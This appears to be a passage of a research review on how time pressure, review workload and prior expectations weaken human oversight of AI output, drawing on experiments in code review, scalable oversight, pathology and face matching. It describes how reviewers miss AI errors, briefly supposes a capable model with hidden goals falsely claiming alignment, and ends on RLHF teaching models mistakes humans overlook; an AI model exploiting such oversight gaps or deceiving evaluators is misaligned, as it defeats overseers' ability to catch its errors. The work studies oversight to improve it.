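Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that moderate time pressure, for limited periods, could make people more efficient at well-structured, straightforward tasks. Their students did not report more frustration or less motivation under pressure. But the students could choose to keep working and lose points, which counted for a negligible part of the course grade. Most had never reviewed requirements before, so they had little established practice for the pressure to disrupt. The study found no statistically significant loss, but a loss may still have occurred.

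Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment in which 106 students had to choose software to buy. Those under time pressure worked faster and concentrated on higher-level topics rather than details. Students who were under time pressure and also had to justify their choice in writing searched for information most effectively. A written justification may therefore offset some of the harm of time pressure, though the task did not involve finding hidden faults.

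Several studies of whole projects found that pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it, a pattern called an inverted U. In one study of 66 company projects, budget pressure reduced time and effort only up to a certain level. These results concern productivity, so they don't show that reviewers under the same pressure still catch as many errors.

Time pressure can only increase efficiency if people have something to cut. In another experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, 60 people wrote database queries. Those with less time wrote fewer correct queries in total and no more per minute. The researchers suggested that participants had no good way to work faster. A code reviewer who usually spends ten minutes polishing comments could save time by polishing less, but someone with five seconds to approve a command could only save time by reading less.

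Experience might also protect people from the effects of time pressure, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, accountants who knew their subject well did better under time pressure, while those who knew less did worse. In a software maintenance experiment, however, less knowledgeable participants sped up more, and Mäntylä and colleagues found no effect of knowledge. Tiredness may matter too, since a study of nurses linked time pressure to lower patient safety only among those with high burnout. Attention can also decline over a long session even without a deadline.

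### AI-written code and the review queue

AI tools can put reviewers under time pressure even without a deadline, because they increase the number of changes to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The number of pull requests eventually reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

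The share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout this period, about half of all pull requests were approved without a comment, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

As in the testing experiments, people did more reviewing in total but less per item. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it later had 310. If the review rates applied to the same periods, the number with a written reviewer comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number no colleague had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

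Queues also grew longer. At the peak, the slowest tenth of completed changes took at least 66 hours from the first piece of work to completion. That figure later fell, but mostly because more changes bypassed human review. Among changes that a reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

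He et al. didn't measure how long anyone spent reading, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers hurried. An approval without a comment may follow a careful check that found nothing. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its queue may have grown faster than most.

Evidence from other projects is less consistent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by AI agents were completed faster, on average, than those by people, though four of the five agents' pull requests drew more comments. The agents may also have been given simpler tasks. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without any explicit review, and did so faster than other kinds. When a pull request closes quickly, it may therefore be because nobody checked the change.

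*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people may have caused it. Human comments per thousand lines also fell, which may mean that reviewers were paying less attention.

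### What merge and revert rates can reveal

Despite the growing load, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests merged into the company's code fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change declined slightly.

The merge rate, like any approval rate, can't show whether reviewers are missing faults. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after approval. If reviewers had started letting through many more faults that break software within days, reverts should have become more common.

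However, the revert rate could be flat because AI-written code contains fewer such faults, because the automated reviewers catch them, or because human reviewers never caught many of them. The revert rate also leaves out faults that developers patch rather than revert, and any that nobody has noticed yet.

A large rise in missed faults can also produce few extra reverts. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty, and its reviewers go from catching 30 of the faulty ones to catching 20. Missed faults rise by half, from 20 to 30. If the team eventually reverts one in five of these, monthly reverts rise from four to six, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays constant. At a revert rate of 1%, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100 goes from 10 reverts to 31.

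He and colleagues also checked how often developers had to fix their own work. In the week after completing an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the difference seems to come from developers being busier. He and colleagues call the result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix involved the same files as the earlier change.

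## How does expecting an answer to be right change what a reviewer finds?

A reviewer who expects an item to be sound can miss a fault even with plenty of time. The expectation can affect what they look up, how they judge what they find, and when they decide they have looked enough.

### Searching, weighing and stopping

Suppose the reviewer of the painkiller reply has an hour instead of two minutes, but a colleague has told them that these replies are always fine. The reply's fourth paragraph still gives twice the safe daily dose.

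The colleague's remark may first affect what the reviewer searches for. The reviewer can confirm on a medical site that the drug reduces fever even if the dose in the answer is wrong, so only looking up the maximum dose can reveal the error.

The remark may also affect how the reviewer weighs evidence. A reviewer who attributes a leaflet's lower dose to a difference in tablet strength would probably not question the tablet strength in a leaflet that agreed with the reply. Either leaflet could be about a different tablet, so questioning only the one that disagrees is biased.

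A label alone can change how reviewers judge code. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which people reviewed human-written code that was labelled as computer-generated. Participants admitted that they were biased about such code, and some justified their judgements by calling it "too complex and less understandable". The paper also describes an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked at information other than the code more than they later reported. Asking reviewers what influenced them is therefore a poor way to detect the bias.

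Finally, an expectation affects when the reviewer stops. In the earlier example of a reply with five claims, the reviewer expected one reply in ten to contain a fault and approved once the chance of a fault fell below 5%, which happened after three correct claims. If the colleague's remark persuades the reviewer that only one reply in twenty is faulty, the chance falls from 5% to about 4% after one correct claim, and the reviewer stops there. If one reply in ten is in fact faulty, the reviewer now misses four faults in five instead of two in five, without misreading anything.

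### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The most direct evidence on AI review comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*. They study scalable oversight, or how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable AI systems. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each person 48 questions, with two possible answers each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

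Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer and explanation from gpt-4-0613, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions for checking the answer, such as looking up a particular Lojban word. Everyone revised their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and gave a final probability.

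| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and suggestions | 73% | 6 points |
| AI answer only | 74% | 4 points |
| No AI answer (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every AI answer unread | 75% | none |

The suggestions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Participants could have matched or beaten their average score by accepting every AI answer, and saved about 16 hours of research each.

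The AI system got 36 of the 48 questions right. Participants who saw only its answers averaged about 35.5 correct, so as a group they must have changed about as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones.

The ten people who worked without AI answers were not part of the randomised comparison, but their scores varied more than those of the 106 people who saw the answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the AI answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI answers may have pulled everyone's scores towards the AI system's own accuracy, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

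More worryingly, participants were more confident in the AI system's answers after the research than before it, even when those answers were wrong. People who saw only the AI answers did gain more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. If the odds they gave to a wrong answer doubled, the odds they gave to a right one roughly quadrupled. People who also received the suggestions gained just as much confidence in wrong answers but less in right ones.

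Participants' written explanations include examples of all three steps. One participant described researching each suggestion to see whether the result "aligned with" the AI answer, and so was looking for agreement. Another relied on the suggestions, concluded that the evidence in a legal question was admissible, and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B". A third stopped because "no information" specifically disputed the AI answer, and said they could have put their confidence at 100%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of an answer's claims made people more confident in the whole answer.

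Poor suggestions may have contributed. For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. On average, only 39% were, and only 55% of those the AI system had marked as high priority. Some people may also have followed the suggestions mechanically.

In the longer version that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the 39 people in a later wave also became more confident in wrong answers after research, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer. However, the suggestions lowered accuracy only in the earlier wave of 67 people, from 74% to 72%. The researchers had changed the instructions as well as the pay, so they can't tell which change made the difference, or whether the later wave was too small to show the same loss.

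A preliminary experiment had given people less time but let them question an AI system. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, spending about seven minutes on each and chatting with an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the chat. The probability participants gave that the model's answer was right rose from about 53% to 81%, although the model was right 75% of the time.

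Participants who read both arguments scored 73%, and the rest scored 69%, a difference that was not significant. But those who read both shifted less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs to be replicated. The finding fits older research in which considering the opposite conclusion reduced confirmation bias.

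Expectations also vary between people. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants' attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they reviewed AI suggestions than demographic factors were. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about the task.

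Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to simple procedures and questions with two possible answers. Expert reviewers might do better, and so might anyone checking easier material. Participants' motivation probably varied, and at least one person passed the work to somebody else. The researchers also say their results reveal little about the prospects for scalable oversight in general. A current model would probably make fewer errors on these questions, which might make those errors harder to find.

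### What an empty search is worth

Finding nothing against an answer is evidence that it is right, and the evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers, 75 of which are right, and finds evidence against 40% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. That exposes 10 of the 25 wrong answers and leaves 90 answers that the reviewer found nothing against. Since 75 of those 90 are right, the reviewer should be about 83% confident in each of them.

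In general, if p is the chance that an answer is right before the search and e is the chance that the search would expose a wrong one:

confidence after finding nothing = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

The table applies the formula to a system with 75% accuracy.

| Chance that the search exposes a wrong answer | Justified confidence after finding nothing | Justified average confidence in wrong answers |
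|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 77% | 69% |
| 40% | 83% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 19% |

A reviewer who is 95% confident in an answer after a search that finds no errors is assuming that the search would have caught about 84% of wrong answers. Twenty minutes of reading about an unfamiliar area of law is unlikely to be that thorough, so it justifies a smaller increase in confidence.

The last column of the table gives a benchmark for the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. When the search exposes 40% of wrong answers, a well-calibrated reviewer is 83% confident in 15 of the 25 wrong answers and not at all confident in the other 10, an average of 50%. Even a weak search should lower average confidence in wrong answers, because it sometimes exposes one, but participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up.

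The published averages make it unlikely that participants simply trusted the AI system too little before their research and that the research corrected this. By a rough calculation, which assumes that participants initially trusted right and wrong answers equally, those who saw only the AI answers put the odds of an answer being right at about 3 to 1 before the research, which matches the system's true accuracy of 75%.

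A more serious alternative explanation is that the evidence was misleading. All participants saw the same 12 wrong answers, and an AI system may get a question wrong because widely available sources support the wrong answer. A careful, unbiased researcher would then also become more confident in it. The experiment lacked a large group who researched the same questions without knowing the AI answer, a comparison that would separate misleading sources from confirmation bias. Participants' accounts suggest that they treated a lack of contradiction as proof, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

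### Reviewing other people's work

People also form expectations about other people's work. In 2008 and 2009, researchers tested reviewers at two orthopaedics journals by sending them a fabricated report of a clinical trial with deliberate errors. The report had two versions, identical except that one reported a positive result for the main outcome and the other reported no difference. The researchers randomly assigned each of 238 reviewers to one version, and 210 returned a review.

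Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 planted errors, while reviewers of the other version found 0.85. The first group also gave the identically worded methods section a higher score, 8.24 against 7.53, and 97.3% of them recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of the other group.

This design is strong because the reviewers had the same errors to find. But there was no neutral version of the report, so we can't tell whether a positive result made reviewers relax or a null result made them look harder for reasons to object. The reviewers may also have been responding to what they wanted to see published rather than what they expected to be correct. They found fewer than one error each on average, even in the version they scrutinized more.

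Reviewers' bias toward positive results may affect what journals publish less than it affects recommendations. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts after submission. Those with positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication after adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, but the uncertainty range was 0.87 to 1.96, so there may have been no difference. In the experiment with the fabricated report, the odds of a favourable recommendation were about nine times as high for the positive version. The two figures are not directly comparable, because editors make the final decision and real manuscripts with null results may differ from positive ones in ways that adjustment can't remove. Even if journals published positive and null results at equal rates, that would not show that reviewers had found the errors in the published papers.

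Expecting a result to be wrong can change a judgement too. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but did not know when. A colleague asked each of them to compare two prints, saying they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in 2000.

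The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information. Only one again called the prints a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew none of the background information, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The experiment tested only five examiners and had no comparison group who saw their old prints without the story, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each examiner had an independent 10% chance of changing their mind, four or more out of five would do so only about once in 2,000 experiments. Even with a 30% chance, it would happen only about 3% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore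 unlikely to explain the result.

Dror and colleagues also argued that the finding would matter even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and no others had changed their decision, since roughly 10% would still have been vulnerable. This argument is weaker, because about 10% of examiners change their decision even without a strong story to sway them. The experiment supports the claim that a strong story can sway experts, but it doesn't establish how many a typical case file would sway. In earlier laboratory work with students, Dror and colleagues had found that emotional context affected judgements of ambiguous prints but had little effect when the match or mismatch was clear.

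Telling the examiners to ignore the story did not protect most of them. Mohanani and colleagues cite similar findings that warning people about a bias, or even giving them some feedback on their own bias, rarely helped. Hiding the information from reviewers doesn't depend on their self-control.

Earlier comments did much less harm in an experiment on code review. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, expected a comment about one kind of bug to make reviewers notice that kind and overlook others. Of the 85 developers in the experiment, 38 reviewed a change containing two bugs in which the program failed to handle a missing value and one in which it returned a wrong result. Some of them saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the missing-value bugs.

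| | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Found the other missing-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Found the wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The comment helped reviewers find a second example of a bug that developers often don't look for. The difference in how often they found the wrong-result bug could easily be chance, and Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing comments act as useful reminders. But the experiment was too small to rule out that the comment made the wrong-result bug harder to find. The odds of finding it with the comment could have been anywhere from about a tenth to twice the odds without it. The other 47 developers reviewed a different code change, where the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for. That comment made no significant difference to how often they found either kind of bug.

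The comment in this experiment told reviewers that the code had a fault, so it gave them no reason to think the rest was sound and might even have made them more suspicious. An earlier reviewer's approval could have a different effect. Spadini and colleagues cite a study of tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects that found an association between the share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone a change was to defects. Other factors were more strongly associated with defect-proneness, and a study of past votes can't show that the earlier votes influenced the later ones.

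Experience may not protect reviewers much from confirmation bias. Spadini and colleagues report that researchers had not found that experience reduces the bias in software work, though some studies found less of it among testers trained in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing.

### When deferring makes sense

Accepting an answer from a source that is usually right can be reasonable, and is not in itself evidence of bias. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants got 55% of the answers right on their own, barely better than guessing, while the AI system got 75%. Anyone who had to answer such a question without further information should have accepted the system's answer. One participant in the main experiment, who couldn't understand a legal question, reasoned soundly when they accepted the AI answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

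Deferring to an AI system can produce results that look like good oversight. In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI system answered difficult questions better than the people or the system did alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the conversations about factual questions. Participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the system, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants who sent no messages did best. Participants may therefore have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the system's answers to the rest.

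Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI system is right on 75% of the rest. Together they will answer 30% + (0.7 × 75%), or about 83%, correctly, even though the person has found no flaws in the system's reasoning. As the system learns the facts that the person knows, the pair's advantage over the system alone disappears.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the experiment's other task, which involved questions about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. But few people could have known those answers already, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the explanation.

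The case for deference is weaker in safety review because the reviewer's job is to catch wrong answers. A reviewer who accepts every answer catches none of them, so the company would release the same answers without review. The same problem arises in the fingerprint experiment. A sensible examiner would believe the FBI if it really had established that two prints didn't match. But an examiner who repeats the FBI's conclusion adds no evidence, and a court that counts the examiner's opinion as a separate one will be misled.

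Whether to approve an answer also depends on how bad each mistake would be. A reviewer who is 75% confident that an answer is right should hold it back if approving a wrong answer would be more than three times as bad as delaying a right one. If the reviewer searches for errors and finds none, and this justifies 83% confidence, the threshold rises to five times. At 95% confidence, it is 19 times. If approving a wrong answer would do ten times the harm of delaying a right one, an overconfident reviewer at 95% approves the answer and a well-calibrated reviewer at 83% holds it back, even though both found the same evidence.

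A model's good record justifies deferring to it only on the kinds of questions that record covers. Recchia and colleagues describe an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful AI model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. The evaluator may be inclined to believe the claim because the model is usually accurate and the evaluator's employer would prefer a favourable result. Neither fact is good evidence for the claim, since a capable model with other goals could also answer legal questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues have not tested reviewers on such a claim. They recommend that researchers check whether oversight methods still work when reviewers already know, or can guess, what the model will say.

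## Does time pressure make confirmation bias worse?

Psychologists have generally expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because someone in a hurry has less chance to find evidence against what they already believe. Older studies of criminal investigators and mock jurors seem to support this, but later experiments with pathologists and software testers found no increase. When an AI system offers an answer, people rely on it somewhat more if they are hurried, partly because hurrying makes their own judgement worse.

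People in a hurry may also change their minds less without being more biased. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was 90% sure that an output was sound should have dropped to 75% after a warning, or risen to 96% after an all-clear of the same strength. Suppose a hurried reviewer treats a warning as only 1.7 times as common for flawed outputs as for sound ones, when it is really three times as common, and underrates an all-clear by the same amount. The reviewer then drops to about 84% after a warning or rises to about 94% after an all-clear. Their old belief counts for more, but they have discounted both signals equally. If time pressure had increased confirmation bias, they would have discounted the warning more than the all-clear.

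### Investigators and mock jurors

The psychologists Karl Ask and Pär Granhag gave criminal investigators the preliminary findings of a homicide case and asked them to assess it, including how likely the main suspect was to be guilty. Some investigators worked under high time pressure and others under low. All of them then read a witness statement that supported or contradicted the suspect's guilt, and assessed the case again. According to Rosbach and colleagues, those under high time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs and less on the new information.

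Ask (2006) reports in his doctoral thesis that 49 investigators rated a witness who contradicted the main hypothesis as less reliable than one who supported it, although the two witnesses had the same background and saw the events under the same conditions. This is confirmation bias whether or not there is a deadline. Investigators with a strong need for closure, meaning a wish for a quick and firm answer, were also less likely to revise their view of the case after reading the witness's statement. A deadline may create a similar wish.

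The 49 people were split across two levels of time pressure and two kinds of witness, leaving only about a dozen per combination, which is too few to measure an effect precisely. If hurried investigators relied less on the statement regardless of which conclusion it supported, they may have been reading less carefully without being more biased.

The beliefs people fall back on may also come from their job. In another of Ask's studies, 50 investigators and 68 students read the same evidence after hearing one of two hypotheses about a homicide. The students interpreted the evidence to fit the hypothesis they had heard, while the investigators interpreted it as incriminating whichever hypothesis they had heard. A hurried AI reviewer might likewise fall back on a general attitude to AI systems and forget what a colleague said about the system under review.

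Rosbach and colleagues also say that a clock timer notably increased confirmation bias in an experiment on legal judgement by Ivan Hernandez and Jesse Preston. The experiment mainly tested whether hard-to-read text could reduce the bias. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Difficult-to-read font reduces political polarity, study finds*, participants first read documents that praised or criticised a defendant, and then a summary of the evidence against him. Those who had read the criticism were much more likely to convict. When the summary was in a hard-to-read font, both groups were more moderate. Hernandez (2013) argues in *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias* that the difficulty made people read more analytically.

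According to the published abstract, quoted in a blog post by Durusau, the font did not reduce the bias when participants were under cognitive load, meaning that something else was taking up their mental capacity. This is weaker than a finding that hurry increases the bias. Suppose the gap in conviction rates between the two groups is 40 percentage points with normal text, 25 with difficult text, and 40 with difficult text and a timer. The timer has cancelled the benefit of the difficult text, but the bias is no stronger than with normal text and no timer.

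A similar prediction has failed for the truth effect, a related bias in which people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) expected hurried people to rely more on familiarity, but time pressure did not increase the effect in three experiments.

### Ten seconds to judge a tumour

Rosbach and colleagues ran the most direct test involving an AI system. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour, so an estimate that is too high can lead to a false negative and the wrong treatment.

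The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an estimate from a real AI model, which had highlighted the cells it counted. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

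The researchers were looking for false confirmation, an idea they took from a study of doctors who used an AI aid to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of those doctors revised a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

Rosbach and colleagues selected the 216 cases where the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and the expert's first estimate, the AI estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. They compared the gap between the AI estimate and the expert's first estimate with the gap between the AI estimate and the final estimate. The slope of the line relating the two gaps is the share of the original gap that remained.

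Suppose an expert first estimates 40% and the AI system estimates 60%, a gap of 20 points. With a slope of 0.65, the final estimate is 13 points from the AI system's, at 47%. With a slope of 0.56, it is about 11 points away, at 49%. A slope of 1 would mean that experts ignored the advice, and a slope of 0 that they adopted it completely. (The paper's formula subtracts in an order that would make these slopes negative, but its explanation of the result fits the reading given here.)

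Across all 216 cases the slope was 0.61, so experts ended up closer to the AI estimate when it had been close to their own initial estimate. This doesn't prove confirmation bias, because an expert who treated agreeable and disagreeable advice alike, always moving 39% of the way towards it, would produce the same slope. That expert would end about 6 points from the AI estimate after a gap of 10, and about 18 points away after a gap of 30.

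The researchers therefore ran a second analysis to check whether experts gave more weight to advice close to their own view. They calculated how much the final estimate depended on the expert's first estimate and how much on the AI system's.

| | AI estimate within 15 points of the expert's | AI estimate further away |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Influence of the AI estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
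| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The pattern fits confirmation bias, but the evidence is weak. When the two estimates are close, it is hard to tell which one the expert followed, so the figures in the first column are imprecise. Judging from the published standard errors, the difference between 0.60 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also applied stricter selection rules to the close cases, so the columns may differ in more than the distance between the estimates. The higher confidence could also be reasonable, since agreement between two separate judgements is usually a sign that they are right.

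### What changed under the timer

Rosbach and colleagues expected the timer to strengthen the link between close advice and its adoption, but the slope fell.

| | No timer | Ten-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (share of the gap that remained) | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average advice weight | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.63 |

They concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, but they did not test the difference between the slopes. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, which treats the two sets of cases as independent, suggests that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six if the timer had no effect. They also did not repeat their second analysis for timed and untimed images. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether time pressure changed how differently experts treated advice that agreed with them and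 advice that didn't.

The lower slope means that hurried experts moved further towards the AI estimate, about 44% of the way instead of 35%. The advice weight, which compares how far someone moved with how far they still were from the advice, measures much the same thing. Across all 560 estimates, it showed a statistically significant increase (one-sided p = 0.005). The apparent weakening of confirmation bias and the greater reliance on AI may therefore be largely the same result.

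Even the greater reliance has another possible explanation. Experts appear to have made their first estimates of the timed images under time pressure too, and hasty estimates probably vary more from one attempt to the next. Suppose an expert guesses 40% in a hurry and would have guessed 50% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate is 60%, that 10-point change would be counted as reliance on the AI, even though the AI did not cause it. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much estimates change without advice.

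Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists at work usually feel pressure from the volume of samples and rarely from a countdown for each image. They also recruited participants through a professional network, so these experts may not be typical.

### Following the machine more often

A second experiment used a simpler task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recruited 129 people online, most of whom probably had no professional experience of the task. Each person judged 78 pairs of photographs, which disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, with no time limit for answering. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

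The researchers started with a real algorithm that got all 78 pairs right, then reversed its verdict on six of its closest calls, two at each time limit. This left the system right about 72 pairs, or 92.3%, and the researchers told participants so.

| | Two seconds | Five seconds | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
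| Answers changed after seeing the verdict | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy where the system was wrong | 44% | 45% | 31% |

The first row is a calculation from the published averages. Participants gained most from the system when they had only two seconds, and they changed their answers more often than when they had ten. If time pressure had made them stick to their first answers, they would have changed them less often. Their final accuracy was still well below the 92.3% they could have reached by accepting all of the system's verdicts.

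Most of the increase in changed answers under time pressure seems to come from people disagreeing with the system more often, rather than from a greater willingness to give way. Hua and colleagues point out that people whose first answers were worse had more occasions to disagree with an accurate system. By a rough calculation, participants disagreed with it on about 31% of pairs at ten seconds and 36% at two seconds, and gave way in just under half of those cases at both speeds.

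Participants also switched to the system's answer much more often when they were less confident in their own. When the system was wrong, they switched on 33% of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, and on 6.7% of those where they had said "definitely". They switched at almost the same rates when the system was right. Some participants who doubted their own correct answers therefore dropped them because of a wrong verdict.

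The timer did not significantly increase the number of system errors that participants accepted (p = 0.29), but the experiment could easily have missed an increase. Judging from the published figures, participants were initially right in about 340 of their 774 decisions on the six error pairs, or about 115 for each time limit. The experiment would have needed about 200 such decisions for each limit to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 44% in the share of correct initial answers that participants gave up.

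Hua and colleagues first ran the experiment with an easier set of faces. The results were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants did too well on their own for the system to help much. The finding that time pressure increases reliance on the system therefore comes from one of two experiments.

### When the bias is already strong

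*Confirmation bias and time pressure*, by Salman, Turhan and colleagues, defines confirmation bias in software testers as designing relatively more tests that are consistent with a program's specification than tests that are inconsistent with it. For example, if a specification says that a form accepts ages from 18 to 99, entering 30 is a consistent test, while entering letters is an inconsistent one because it checks a case the specification does not mention.

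In an earlier experiment by Salman and two colleagues, testers designed considerably more confirmatory tests than disconfirmatory ones, but time pressure did not significantly increase that tendency. If most of a tester's work is already confirmatory, a deadline can't make it much more so. Salman and colleagues have since run three replications of the experiment.

A deadline can let more faults through even if it does not increase the bias. Suppose an unhurried tester writes 20 tests, of which 16 confirm that the program meets its specification and four check unusual cases. A hurried tester writes eight confirmatory tests and two for unusual cases. For both testers, 80% of the tests are confirmatory, but the hurried tester has half as many chances to find a fault that the specification does not cover.

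### Your own view or the machine's

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias takes over under time pressure, so that hurried people rely less on their own first judgement and more on the machine's, whether or not the two agree. The pathology and face-matching results both point in this direction, but evidence from luggage screening is mixed. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an automated aid under greater time pressure, while Rieger and colleagues found no such increase in their experiment.

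Rosbach and colleagues think lower confidence may be part of the reason. But the pathologists' confidence fell by only 0.02 on a five-point scale, and Hua and colleagues found broadly similar confidence at all three time limits. People may have relied more on the machine without feeling less confident, or their hurried first judgements may have been less accurate.

Someone who is right 63% of the time after two seconds has more reason to defer to a system that is right 92% of the time than someone who is right 68% of the time after ten seconds. Neither experiment shows that hurried people defer more than their lower accuracy justifies, so neither establishes that time pressure increases automation bias.

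These results can be reconciled with the study of criminal investigators if hurried people use whichever answer takes the least effort. The investigators already had a view of the case, and revising it meant reading and weighing a witness statement. The pathologists saw a single number, and the face-matching participants saw one word. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied how much effort the advice took to use. If it is right, a hurried reviewer would readily adopt a short verdict but fall back on prior belief when the advice is a long explanation.

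In much AI safety review, the machine's answer is also the thing under review. A reviewer who believes the painkiller replies are usually fine will tend to approve the wrong dose, whether they rely on that belief or simply accept the figure in front of them. Reviewers who distrust the AI system have a reason to look harder, but accepting its answer is quicker. The pathology and face-matching experiments did not report separate results for people who distrusted the system, so they don't show which influence is stronger when time is short.

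## Why do reviewers accept wrong answers from AI systems?

When a colleague writes about a subject they don't understand, the argument often wanders or the technical terms are slightly off. A language model can write as smoothly about a mistaken claim as about a correct one, so the reviewer gets fewer hints about where to look and has to check more of the facts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers are also less likely to object when objecting takes extra work, and sometimes just because they know an answer came from an AI system.

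### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's approval, which can make the remaining mistakes harder to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of the model's outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model learns not to penalise it, so training doesn't discourage it.

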